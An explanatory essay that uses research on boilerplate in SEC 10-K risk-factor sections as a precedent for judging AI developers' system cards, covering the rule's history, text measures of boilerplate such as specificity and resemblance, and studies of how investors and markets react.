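# Boilerplate risk-factor disclosure in securities filings as a precedent for AI system cards

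## What are risk-factor sections and system cards, and why compare them?

Since 2005, a federal rule has required most public companies in the United States to describe the main risks to their business in the risk-factor section of a public annual report. Researchers in accounting, finance and law have since studied how useful these descriptions are. The usual complaint is that they are boilerplate, with wording so general or so widely copied that a reader learns little about the particular company. AI developers now publish similar documents about their models, called system cards. Research on system cards is still new, so the older research on risk factors is worth consulting as a precedent, provided that the two kinds of document are alike in the ways that matter.

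### The 10-K and its risk-factor section

The 10-K is the annual report that a US public company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Its topics follow a set order. According to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, Item 1 describes the business, Item 7 gives management's account of the year's results, and Item 8 contains the financial statements, which an independent accountant audits. Companies also file a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters.

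The company writes the filing itself, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate. The law forbids false or misleading statements about anything material, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. SEC staff review filings and may send a comment letter asking the company to explain or change what it wrote, but the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of any filing.

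Every 10-K goes onto EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. The SEC (2005) described the followers of the largest companies as institutional and retail investors, the financial press, and analysts who continually look for new information. Lawyers also read the filings, especially after a share price has fallen and somebody wants to know whether the company gave warning.

Item 1A of the 10-K is the risk-factor section. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for most disclosure outside the financial statements, sets out what the section must contain. According to the text in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, give each one a descriptive heading, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its securities. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. Since amendments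 in 2020, companies that list them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". Smaller companies may leave the section out of the 10-K, as the SEC noted in a 2019 proposal.

The rule does not require companies to estimate how likely each risk is or to say what they are doing about it. In a consultation on its disclosure rules, the SEC (2016) asked whether companies should have to discuss each risk's probability and its effect on performance. It was also aware of a suggestion from Tom Lin, who had written a law review article on the subject, that companies sort every risk into one of three tiers by likelihood and one of three by impact. The current rule includes neither idea. SEC staff also discouraged mitigating language in risk factors because they feared it would weaken investors' sense of how large the risk was. Companies that describe their risk management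 usually do so elsewhere in the filing.

Despite the rule, much of the list is typically generic. In 2016 the SEC gave the examples of failure to compete successfully, general economic conditions, changes in regulation, and dependence on the management team. It also said that companies often start from the risk factors of others in their industry or circumstances and do not always tailor them.

Two invented sentences show the difference that tailoring makes. "A downturn in the economy could reduce demand for our products" is a warning in the everyday sense, but it would be true of both a bakery chain and a jet-engine maker, and it adds nothing to what the reader already knew. "One customer, whose contract ends next June, buys 38 per cent of the valves from our only plant" is also a warning, but it could come from only one company. It gives an investor new information, which they could act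 on by looking up the customer, asking about the renewal, or selling.

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have spread quickly through risk-factor sections. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for AI-related words. About 4% of companies mentioned AI as a risk in their filings for 2020, compared with 43% for 2024, though many of the passages were generic or lacked detail on mitigation. About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in the risk-factor section but not in the description of their business. These companies may not use AI but still fear competitors or fraudsters who do, or they may be copying a fashionable risk from one another. A keyword count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

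### How the requirement grew

Risk factors began as a remedy for poor offering documents. A company that wants to sell securities to the public must first file a registration statement, which the SEC can suspend by a stop order. It suspended those of Universal Camera in 1945 and Doman Helicopters in 1963, in part because the companies had not adequately disclosed the speculative side of their business. Such cases led to the SEC's first guidance on risk factors in 1964 and a further set of guides in 1968. The guidance listed five things that could make an offering speculative: no operating history, no recent profits, the company's financial position, the nature of its existing or proposed business, and the lack of a market for its shares. The SEC observed in 2016 that these five had not changed in half a century. They apply best to a new or financially weak company raising money from the public,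 so for many years the companies that disclosed risk factors were mainly those making a public offering and foreign issuers filing their own form of annual report.

In 1995 Congress gave companies that weren't required to disclose their risks a reason to do so. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act shields a company's forecasts and other forward-looking statements from liability if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard 2014) describes how courts read "accompany" loosely, so a company could set out its risks once in a periodic filing and refer to them in press releases and conference calls. Cautionary language in annual reports was voluntary for ten years after the Act passed, and the companies that feared a shareholder lawsuit had the most to gain from including it.

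The SEC made the practice compulsory in 2005, as a small part of a large reform of public offerings. The release is dated July, and the new rules took effect on 1 December. From then on, most public companies had to include Item 1A in the 10-K and report material changes each quarter. The SEC noted at the time that many companies had been including risk factors for years, perhaps to take advantage of the safe harbor and of a similar defence that judges had developed. So the mandatory section built on text that companies had already been writing with lawsuits in mind.

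The SEC expected the risk-factor section to add little work, because companies already had to gather the information needed to evaluate their material risks for other parts of the annual report. It estimated that all the new items in periodic reports and related registration statements, including risk factors, would take companies a combined 43,000 or so hours of staff time and about $4.5 million in outside fees each year. Spread over several thousand filers, the staff time comes to roughly one working day each.

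Paul Atkins, one of the commissioners who supported the rule, recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech he gave in Dallas in February 2026 as the agency's chairman, that he and his colleagues anticipated a concise discussion, perhaps two or three pages, of "what keeps management up at night". The section is instead one of the longest in the 10-K on average, and Atkins called it disclosure written "by lawyers for lawyers". His recollection is limited evidence, since it comes after twenty years and from an official who wants to shorten the section. But it agrees with the 2005 cost estimate, and the lengths are not in dispute. A study that the SEC cited in 2016 found an average of 22 risk factors over eight pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give an average of 13 pages for recent filings by Fortune 500 companies, but these companies are larger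 than most, so the higher figure alone doesn't prove that the sections have grown.

### What AI developers publish

The AI documents have a shorter history and less settled names. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short, structured account of a machine-learning model's intended uses, measured performance, underlying data and ethical caveats. The system card came later. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, defines it as a disclosure about how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. Proponents of the wider scope argued that a model's effects depend on where and how people use it, and on safeguards such as usage policies and monitoring. Developers now use the name for the document they publish with a new model to report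 its tests, known risks and safeguards, though some still call it a model card.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. To learn whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, a reader needs a framework compliance report, in which the developer describes how it applied the framework to a particular model or over a period. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Some developers put this material in the system card instead.

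Of the three, the system card is the most similar to Item 1A, since both describe what could go wrong. But a system card also covers safeguards, which companies mostly leave out of their risk factors, and it appears with a product rather than yearly. Safety frameworks and compliance reports are more loosely comparable to an idea the SEC raised in 2016, when it asked whether companies should have to disclose when they waive or change their own risk limits. The SEC cited Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, where a court-appointed examiner discussed evidence that management had disregarded the firm's risk controls. A limit published by a bank or an AI laboratory can falsely reassure readers if the company may set it aside without telling them.

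### The case for comparing them

Risk-factor sections and system cards are comparable because insiders write both for outsiders who rely on them. A company knows its own weak points better than its shareholders do, and a developer has run tests on its model that outsiders have not. If either leaves out a risk or describes it vaguely, readers have no easy way of finding out, because a document that omits a risk looks the same as one with no such risk to report.

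Securities filings are subject to partial checks. Officers certify the report, SEC staff may query it, and shareholders can sue. But the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, not the list of risks. Much of that list concerns events that may never happen, so even a diligent reader can seldom show that a warning is wrong.

NTIA found this difficulty in the documents that AI developers were then issuing voluntarily. In March 2023 Meta had listed the sources of the training data for its LLaMA model with percentages, including 67% from a single collection of web pages. For the successor, Llama 2, it referred only to a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. NTIA argued that the systems may or may not justify such differences between documents, and that the differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from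 unknowns". These examples concern how the companies built their models rather than what the models might do to people, but readers face the same problem in both cases.

NTIA also used securities regulation as a model, though for a narrower purpose. It suggested that the federal government could make AI disclosures easier to access, as the SEC does for company filings through EDGAR. That suggestion doesn't address whether the disclosures would contain useful information, a question that two decades of risk factors can help answer.

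A risk-factor section can be read as information or as legal cover. Managers may be telling investors what worries them so that investors can adjust, or they may be building a record of warnings that the company can produce in court. Atkins described both purposes in his speech and said that how to shorten the section may depend on which one is taken to be primary. A company that wants to inform investors will leave out what everybody knows, put the worst risk first and rewrite when circumstances change. One that wants protection will include every contingency a plaintiff might raise, stay close to competitors' wording and delete nothing, because omitting a warning is riskier than including an unnecessary one. The law firm Shearman & Sterling told the SEC before the 2016 consultation that companies have little incentive to cut unless the liability rules change. But a long section may also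 reflect many serious risks. Another commenter opposed any cap on the number of risk factors, arguing that a company in that position should not have to choose among them.

Both readings can be true of one document, and even of one sentence. Congress tried to make them coincide by reserving the protection of the 1995 act for "meaningful" cautions. If courts hold companies to that word, a lawyer who wants the strongest defence will ask for the most specific warning, which also helps the investor. But if courts accept vague warnings, a company can protect itself without informing investors, and it will use the vague text because that takes less work to write.

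A system card can likewise both inform readers and protect the developer. A precise account of a failed safety test gives customers and governments information they could not get elsewhere, and if the failure recurs in public, the developer can say that it disclosed the problem. But critics, competitors and anyone who later sues can also use that account against the developer. A general warning that the model may sometimes produce harmful output carries much less of that risk, and the developer can reuse it unchanged for the next model.

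## How do researchers measure boilerplate?

A reader can recognise a generic warning in a single filing, but nobody can read thousands of risk-factor sections a year and grade them consistently, so researchers use measures that a program can compute. They measure the text's length, the names and figures in it, the wording it shares with competitors' filings or with the company's previous one, the difficulty of its sentences, and the topics it covers. Researchers use all of these as proxies for how much an investor learns.

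### Length and specificity

The simplest measure is the number of words in Item 1A. Researchers usually take its natural logarithm, so that a doubling counts the same for a short section as for a long one. Length is hard to interpret because a long section can reflect either serious risks or legal caution. Length also varies by industry. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) reports an average of about 7,600 words in a group of industries that includes drug makers, and about 3,100 in the car industry.

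Hope and colleagues also introduced a measure called specificity. They compute it using named-entity recognition, in which a program finds names and figures in a text and sorts them by type. They count seven types: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

Specificity = number of specific terms ÷ total number of words

The measure excludes very common words such as "the" and "of" from the total word count. In the 14,865 filings studied, which date from 2006 to 2011, the risk-factor section averaged about 5 specific words per 100, compared with 19 in the rest of the 10-K.

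To check the program against human judgment, the researchers asked accounting students to rate 95 risk-factor sections of 1,200 to 2,000 words on a scale from 1 to 5. In the examples included with the instructions, a sentence about fierce competition from unnamed firms earned a 1, and one that named Google's search business, its share of profit and Microsoft's rival product earned a 5. The students' ratings agreed with the program's, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.51, which means either set of ratings accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

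### Wording shared with competitors and with last year

Standardization is the share of a text made up of sentences built from phrases common among the company's industry peers. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, adapted it from a measure that Lang and Stice-Lawrence had applied in 2015 to annual reports from outside the United States. Their version takes four steps:

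1. Collect the risk-factor sections of all companies in the same broad industry, and break every sentence into overlapping three-word phrases.
2. Mark a phrase as common if it appears in at least 10% but no more than 90% of those sections.
3. Mark a sentence as standardized if at least 10% of its phrases are common, or if it contains ten or more common phrases.
4. Divide the number of words in standardized sentences by the number of words in the whole section.

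The third step uses a low threshold. A 30-word sentence contains 28 overlapping three-word phrases, and it counts as standardized if at least three of them are common. By this definition, standardized sentences contain about 55% of the words in the average section.

A percentage of boilerplate means little without its definition, because different cutoffs give different results. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of all companies used in a given year. By that definition, 29% of risk-factor text was boilerplate.

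Resemblance compares two particular texts, usually a company's section this year and its section last year. Nelson and Pritchard turn each text into the set of its three-word phrases and divide the number of phrases in both sets by the number in either. If A and B are the two sets,

Resemblance = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The result runs from 0, for no shared phrases, to 1, for identical sets. Three-word phrases work well because most are rare, so two independently written texts will share very few. Nelson and Pritchard cite a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, over 38 million words long, in which 77% of three-word phrases occurred only once.

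In their scores for real filings, the median resemblance between one year's risk factors and the next was about 0.61 for companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 0.77 for those with a low risk. The average between different companies was 0.02. This is compatible with widespread standardization, because two companies can choose different phrases from the same industry stock. Resemblance also doesn't measure whether a company told readers about a change, as opposed to the silent revision rate for AI safety frameworks, which does.

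### A worked example

In an invented example, a valve maker warns in its 10-K for 2025, "We may lose a major customer, which could reduce our sales." A year later the company writes, "We may lose Halden Marine in June 2027, which could reduce our sales." The first sentence has 11 words and 9 three-word phrases, and the second has 13 words and 11 three-word phrases.

| Only in the 2025 version | In both versions | Only in the 2026 version |
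|---|---|---|
| may lose a | we may lose | may lose Halden |
| lose a major | which could reduce | lose Halden Marine |
| a major customer | could reduce our | Halden Marine in |
| major customer which | reduce our sales | Marine in June |
| customer which could | | in June 2027 |
| | | June 2027 which |
| | | 2027 which could |

The versions have 4 phrases in common out of 16 different ones, so resemblance is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

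The 2025 version contains no names or figures, so its specificity is 0. The 2026 version has an organisation and a date, which gives 2 ÷ 13 = 0.15. If we drop the four very common words ("we", "in", "which" and "our"), as Hope and colleagues do, the score rises to 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. Counting each word of a name separately would raise it further. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the researchers counted the same way.

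Suppose the customer renews for a year, and the company changes "2027" to "2028" in its next filing. Specificity stays at 0.15. Three phrases change, so resemblance between the two sentences is 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57. In a 6,000-word section, the same edit would leave resemblance at about 0.999, although an investor might care more about that change than about anything else in the section.

### Readability and topics

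The Fog index estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The valve maker's 2025 sentence has 11 words, and only "customer" (9.1% of them) counts as difficult, so it scores 0.4 × (11 + 9.1) = 8.0. The 2026 sentence scores 5.2 if the program ignores the syllables in "2027". Real risk-factor text is far harder to read. Dyer and colleagues report a median score of 21.9, which is about the number of years of schooling someone with a doctorate has. The index is crude, since it counts "company" and "operations" as difficult words and can't distinguish a vague long sentence from a precise one.

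Topic models estimate what a text is about. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, each with its own word frequencies. The program finds the topics without being given them in advance, by searching for the groups of words and the mixtures that best account for which words occur together. The output gives the share of each topic in each document and the weight of each word in each topic. For example, if pensions make up 1.5% of a 40,000-word report, the report has an estimated 600 words on pensions.

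Researchers still have to choose the number of topics and name them. Dyer and colleagues chose 150 after testing how well models of different sizes fit held-out filings. They also showed human coders sets of six words, five from one topic and one intruder, such as "inventory" among words about debt. The coders identified intruders most reliably for the 150-topic model. The leading words in its risk-factor topic are "results", "future", "ability", "result" and "adversely". These choices can affect the findings. *When methods matter*, a paper on topic models in finance, examines how they shape the resulting topics.

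Researchers who study boilerplate use topic models mainly to separate shared subjects from shared wording. Two oil drillers will both warn of spills, even if neither copied the other. Cazier and colleagues used a model with 200 topics to control for each section's subjects when comparing its wording with that of its peers.

### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have used both low specificity and high standardization as measures of boilerplate, but Cazier and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between them. This means that one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

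A sentence's specificity score does not always reflect how particular it is to one company. "The recipe for our glaze exists only in our founder's memory" has a specificity of 0, but no competitor would write it, and an investor would want to know it. "The war in Ukraine and tariffs between the United States and China could disrupt our supply chain" names three places in 17 words, so its specificity is 0.18. That is higher than the score of the valve maker's revised warning, although thousands of companies could print the sentence unchanged. A sentence can also be both specific and standardized if it names a customer and ends with the stock phrase "could have a material adverse effect on our business".

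A risk-factor section can score low on specificity and still tell investors something useful. Hope and colleagues reprint the March 2010 risk factors of Tennant, a manufacturer, as an example of low specificity. The text has few names or figures, but it discloses that Tennant's products generally cost more than its competitors' and that some components come from a single supplier. Their example of high specificity, from Williams Controls in 2007, names five customers and gives each one's share of sales for three years. The ranking is reasonable because an investor can do more with the Williams text.

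A general sentence may also be true and relevant. A warning that a recession would reduce demand could be the most important thing to know about a heavily indebted maker of luxury boats. A company may also leave out names to keep them from competitors, which would fit Hope and colleagues' finding that companies with high research spending are less specific. Even when a passage includes names, their effect depends on the rest of the text. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which greater specificity made people more willing to invest when the text focused on the causes of a risk, but did not have the same effect when it focused on the consequences.

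### Unexpected disclosure and event studies

To test whether a disclosure is useful, researchers have to look at what investors do, because text measures only describe the document. This is difficult partly because much of a risk-factor section is predictable. Investors expect a small biotechnology company to list more risks than a water utility, so they learn nothing new from the length of its list.

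Researchers estimate how much a company of a given kind would normally write by regressing the logarithm of the word count on characteristics such as the company's size, growth and number of business lines. The unexpected disclosure is the actual value minus the predicted value. If the model predicts 6,000 words and the company writes 9,000, the unexpected disclosure is ln(9,000) − ln(6,000) = 0.41. Cazier and colleagues use a simpler benchmark. They find the company in the same industry with the most similar business description and subtract the logarithm of its word count.

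"Unexpected" here means only that the researchers' model did not predict it. An analyst who follows the company may have known about the risk for months, and some of the gap may come from a lawyer's preference for detail. The problem is worse for specificity, because the characteristics Hope and colleagues tried explain only about a tenth of its variation. Most of what remains could be information, habit or noise.

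An event study then looks for a market reaction around the day the company files its 10-K. Researchers use three outcomes:

- **Returns.** The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return that a standard pricing model predicts from market movements. Hope and colleagues take it over three days, from the day before the filing to the day after, and ignore the sign, because news about risk can move a price either way. If a share falls 2.5% when the model predicts a rise of 0.6%, the result is 3.1%.
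- **Trading.** Abnormal volume is average daily trading in the same three days minus the average from 60 to 11 days before the filing, divided by that earlier average. A rise from 1 million shares a day to 1.2 million gives 0.2.
- **Volatility.** This is the standard deviation of daily returns, usually over a longer period. Nelson and Pritchard measure it on abnormal returns over 250 trading days, starting two days after the filing. They also measure beta, the degree to which a share moves with the market.

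A three-day window leaves little time for unrelated news to interfere, but the whole 10-K comes out at once, so the market may be reacting to the accounts or to management's discussion of them rather than to the risk factors. Hope and colleagues controlled for the specificity of the rest of the filing and for the reaction to the earlier earnings announcement. They also ran a placebo test, matching each company's 2006 specificity score with the market's reaction to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the risk-factor section was required. The relation between specificity and market reactions did not appear in those years, so the score is less likely to merely reflect some lasting trait of the company.

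A lack of reaction is harder to interpret. The text may contain nothing new, investors may already have learned its contents elsewhere, or they may take longer than three days to absorb it. Measuring volatility over the following year gives investors more time to react, but volatility is also affected by everything else that happens to the company.

### How long and how generic the sections have become

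Risk-factor sections grew quickly after they became compulsory. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the average length rose 44%, from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while specificity fell from 5.57% to 5.22%. Specificity fell because the number of names and figures grew more slowly than the total word count.

The rest of the 10-K was growing too. Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 filings by 10,452 companies and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They attribute virtually all of the growth to three of their 150 topics, each tied to a new requirement. The median increase was about 4,300 words for fair value and impairment (how companies value assets and write them down), 2,200 for internal controls, 2,100 for risk factors and less than 600 for each of the other topics.

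The timing supports their explanation. Text on risk factors grew slowly until 2004, jumped in 2005 when the SEC adopted its rule, and then kept rising. In a comparison set of 16,038 annual reports from outside the United States, the topic was almost absent throughout. But "virtually all" is stronger than the figures can support. The three increases add up to less than 9,000 words, while the median filing grew by about 27,000. These figures don't contradict each other, because medians of parts need not sum to the median of the whole. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advised against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

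The same study scored paragraphs by topic. The three fast-growing topics belong to the compliance category, and the table compares the median scores for risk-factor text with those for all text outside that category.

| Measure | Risk-factor text | Text outside compliance topics |
|---|---|---|
| Words in boilerplate sentences | 29.4% | 23.4% |
| Words in sentences that reuse an eight-word phrase from last year's filing | 85.9% | 64.8% |
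| Words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the filing | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Specific terms per 1,000 words | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| Fog index | 21.9 | 20.8 |

Risk-factor text shares somewhat more phrases with other companies' filings, but it differs more in how much companies repeat from the previous year and how few names and numbers they include. The requirement also led companies with less to report to write generic text. After 2005, companies with the least volatile shares expanded their risk factors more than those with the most volatile shares, and what they wrote was more repetitive and contained fewer figures.

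Later counts show the same trend. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) reports that the typical 10-K had passed 60,000 words by 2017 and that the share of text that changed from year to year had shrunk.

People who read the filings have reached similar conclusions without these formulas. In 2016 the IRRC Institute, which published research for investors, and the accounting firm EY reviewed the risk factors of 50 companies, the five largest in each of ten industries. According to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, the companies most often cited competition, global markets and regulation, and often discussed them generically. When they specified how a risk had changed or what they were doing about it, they usually did so in no more than a sentence. The institute's director, Jon Lukomnik, compared the result to "a laundry list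 of generic risks couched in legalese". Cybersecurity was an exception, as companies had responded to pressure from investors and policymakers by describing the extent, effects and management of the risk more fully. The sample covers only very large companies, but the reviewers could judge meaning, which counting phrases does not capture.

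## Do investors learn anything from risk-factor sections?

Studies of the first years after the 2005 rule mostly found that investors had small reactions to risk-factor sections. Evidence from later years is weaker. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect, because a warning can make a company seem riskier or settle a worry that investors already had. Investors learn something only if the text changes their view, so they can learn nothing from an accurate section if they already knew about the risks.

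### Do companies write about the risks they face?

Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, studied 9,076 annual filings from 2005 to 2008. They counted the words in each risk-factor section and how many of those were on a list of more than 300 risk-related words. The average section had 4,902 words, of which 293 were on the list.

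They first checked whether riskier companies wrote more about risk. Nine of the thirteen company characteristics they tested had a statistically significant relation to the number of risk words. Companies with more debt, lower profits or more volatile shares used more of these words. So did companies with a large audit firm or many analysts following them, which may reflect closer scrutiny as much as greater risk.

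The researchers then sorted the listed words into five categories and paired each category with the characteristic they expected it to match. They paired financing words with debt, tax words with the effective tax rate, litigation words with company size, words about economy-wide risks with beta, and words about the company's own risks with the volatility of its abnormal returns. Each characteristic was more strongly related to its own category than to any other. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the sections are not boilerplate on average.

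The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a law firm keeps a stock paragraph on every common risk and gives each client the ones that apply. An indebted company gets the paragraph on debt, so its filing has more words about financing than a debt-free company's. The subject fits the company, but the wording is still boilerplate, and an investor could have found the debt on the balance sheet. The test does rule out the possibility that all companies print the same list of risks whatever their circumstances.

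### Market reactions to longer sections

The same researchers tested whether investors used the text by measuring how the amount of disclosure related to later market outcomes. They controlled for the company's earlier risk measures so that the results would reflect unexpected disclosure. One outcome was the bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's selling price for a share and the dealer's lower buying price. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that some traders know more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that information is more evenly shared.

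The table compares a company at the 75th percentile of risk-word use with one at the 25th, other things being equal.

| Outcome | Company with more risk words |
|---|---|
| Beta over the following year | 2.5% higher |
| Volatility over the following year | 1.9% higher |
| Bid-ask spread over the following year | 2.7% lower |
| Abnormal return in the three days around filing | 0.68 percentage points lower |

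Investors apparently treated companies that warned more as riskier and paid less for their shares, while the gap in knowledge between traders shrank. For a company worth $640 million, typical of the sample, the difference in return comes to about $4.4 million. As one would hope, words about economy-wide risks predicted beta but not volatility, while words about the company's own risks predicted volatility but not beta. This pattern would be unlikely if long sections came only from cautious lawyers.

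However, the table compares very different filings. The size of the effect implies that the company at the 75th percentile uses about two and a half times as many risk words as the one at the 25th. Most of that gap is predictable from a company's characteristics and its previous filing, which explained about 80% of the variation in disclosure in Campbell and colleagues' model. The standard deviation of the unexplained part is therefore only about 45% of the total (the square root of 0.2). If returns respond to the unexplained part at the same rate, the equivalent difference is about 0.3 percentage points.

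Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted the sentences containing words about risk or uncertainty in each company's whole 10-K and compared the count with the previous year's. Increases were associated with higher volatility and heavier trading around and after the filing, and with more disagreement in how analysts revised their forecasts.

They illustrate the idea with Take-Two Interactive, a video-game publisher that warned in a 10-K filed in January 2006 that it could lose key staff at the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*. Few other companies could have printed that warning. The standard deviation of Take-Two's daily returns rose from 2.6% in the 60 days before the filing to 3.1% in the 60 days after. One company proves little, since other news about Take-Two could have caused the increase.

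Most added sentences are less distinctive, and the findings for them are less favourable to the disclosures. If mining companies add 20 risk sentences on average and one of them adds 25, then 20 belong to an industry-wide change and 5 are the company's own. Kravet and Muslu found weaker relations for the company's own part, which they took as support for critics who call company-level disclosure boilerplate. The industry-wide relation may be stronger because investors learned about the industry from many filings at once, or because the same event, such as a fall in metal prices, alarmed both investors and the people drafting the filings. The difference may also be statistical, since a count of 5 extra sentences is a noisier measure than an industry average, and noise makes any real relation look weaker.

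### When a warning lowers perceived risk

Investors are often unsure how risky a company is, and they may demand a higher return because of that uncertainty. A warning can raise their estimate of the risk while making them more confident in it. Heinle and Smith (2015), whose theoretical model Hope and colleagues rely on, show that the combined effect can raise or lower the share price.

Investors may know that a ferry operator's main terminal stands on a flood plain but not whether a flood would cost the company nothing or $100 million. If the next 10-K discloses that insurance covers all but the first $20 million, investors who had hoped for full cover will see more risk than before, and those who had feared a $100 million loss will see less.

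Testing each kind of risk on its own is one way to separate the two effects. Bao and Datta (2014), in *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, modified the standard topic model to sort the contents of risk-factor sections into types, then tested whether each type was related to investors' perception of risk. Around two thirds of the types had no significant relation. Three types, covering economy-wide risks and liquidity (the ability to raise cash or sell assets quickly), raised perceived risk, while five types of company-specific risk lowered it.

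This partly conflicts with the earlier result that words about a company's own risks predict higher volatility. The methods differ, since one study adds up words from a fixed list and the other uses a program to identify the subjects. A total can hide types of risk with opposite relations to volatility. Types in the two-thirds may show no significant relation because investors ignore them or because too few companies discuss them for a relation to be detectable. Testing many types at the usual 5% threshold will also make about one in twenty of the uninformative ones appear significant by chance.

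*Revealing the risk perception of investors using machine learning* (2024) studied US real estate investment trusts, which own property and pay out most of their income to shareholders, from 2005 to 2019. It also found a calming effect, with most of the risk factors in the trusts' filings associated with lower volatility. The paper's explanation is that the filings resolved uncertainty about risks investors already knew of. This may be especially true of property companies, because investors can see the buildings and know roughly what could go wrong, so the filing mainly adds detail.

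Experiments allow a more direct test, since the researcher controls what each participant knows. In the experiments described earlier, specific text about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest. According to *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, which reports those experiments, such text strengthens the feeling that the uncertainty is knowable. *Fruitless effort?* (2025) reports two experiments on descriptions of how a company manages its risks. Nonprofessional investors judged a company more favourably when it gave a specific description than when it gave none. These results can't show how often investors are influenced in practice, because participants read the text they are handed, whereas shareholders may never open the filing. They also don't show that the participants judged the company correctly, since detail can be reassuring even when the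 risk is serious.

### Credit and option markets

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to read a list of risks, because they gain little if the company does very well but can lose most of the loan if it fails. Researchers can observe lenders' worries in the market for credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and is compensated if the company defaults. At a spread of 1%, protecting $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year.

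In Duffie and Lando's (2001) theory, the spread has two parts. One compensates investors for the risk of default as they understand it, and the other compensates them for not being able to see the company's finances clearly. *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (Chiu, Guan and Kim, 2017) used the 2005 rule to test the second part, with a sample of 7,504 company-quarters from 2003 to 2007, before and after the rule.

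Spreads fell after companies began to include risk-factor sections, but they were higher for companies whose sections had more words and more risk-related terms. Having a section made companies easier to assess, which reduced the part of the spread that compensates investors for limited information, while a longer section indicated a higher risk of default. Text about financing and about the company's own risks mattered most.

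Several details support the idea that the text itself caused the fall. The effect was larger for companies that had not disclosed risk factors voluntarily before 2005, and larger for a company's first mandatory section than for later ones, because in both cases there was more new information to react to. The theory also predicts that clearer accounts should reduce spreads most on short contracts. A healthy company is unlikely to collapse within a year, so the seller of a one-year swap worries mainly that the company may already be in worse shape than it appears. As predicted, the curve relating spreads to contract length became steeper after the rule.

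Credit spreads were generally low in the years before the financial crisis, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make a market trend look like an effect of disclosure. Chiu and colleagues therefore also compared the American companies with Canadian ones, and their main results held. They concede that their control for default risk is imperfect, so they cannot fully separate the effect of clearer disclosure from the effect of a company becoming safer.

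Option prices also reflect investors' uncertainty. An option's price depends on how much traders expect the share to move, and it usually includes an extra charge, called the variance risk premium, because the share could move more than they expect. If changes to a risk-factor section help traders judge how large a company's risks are, this premium should fall even if expected volatility stays the same. The premium therefore measures uncertainty about risk separately from the level of risk, whereas studies of volatility combine the two.

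### What specific text adds

The studies above mostly measure how much companies write. Hope and colleagues held the amount of risk text constant and tested whether investors react more when it includes specific names and figures. They found a small effect. When specificity was one standard deviation higher, the price reaction to the 10-K was larger by 0.08 percentage points, a fiftieth of the sample's average reaction of 4% up or down. Trading volume rose by about 2% of its normal level, but that result was only marginally significant.

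Sums of money, percentages, dates and times were, as a group, significantly related to the price reaction, and money and dates had the strongest individual relations. The names of people, places and organisations were not significantly related to it. This fits the weakness of the measure described earlier, since a sentence can mention three countries and still apply to thousands of companies, while a sum of money is harder to copy from a competitor's filing.

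The relation between specificity and market reactions appeared only among companies that reported no research and development spending, which have fewer secrets to protect. For prices, though, the difference between these companies and the others was not statistically significant, so this part of the evidence is tentative.

Their second test concerns analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Since 2007 the bank has required them to give each share a base-case value, an optimistic "bull" value and a pessimistic "bear" value. In the sample, the range from bear to bull averages 63% of the base value, as it would for a share with a base value of $100, a bull value of $135 and a bear value of $72. If analysts understand a company's risks, shares with wider ranges should later end up further from their base-case values.

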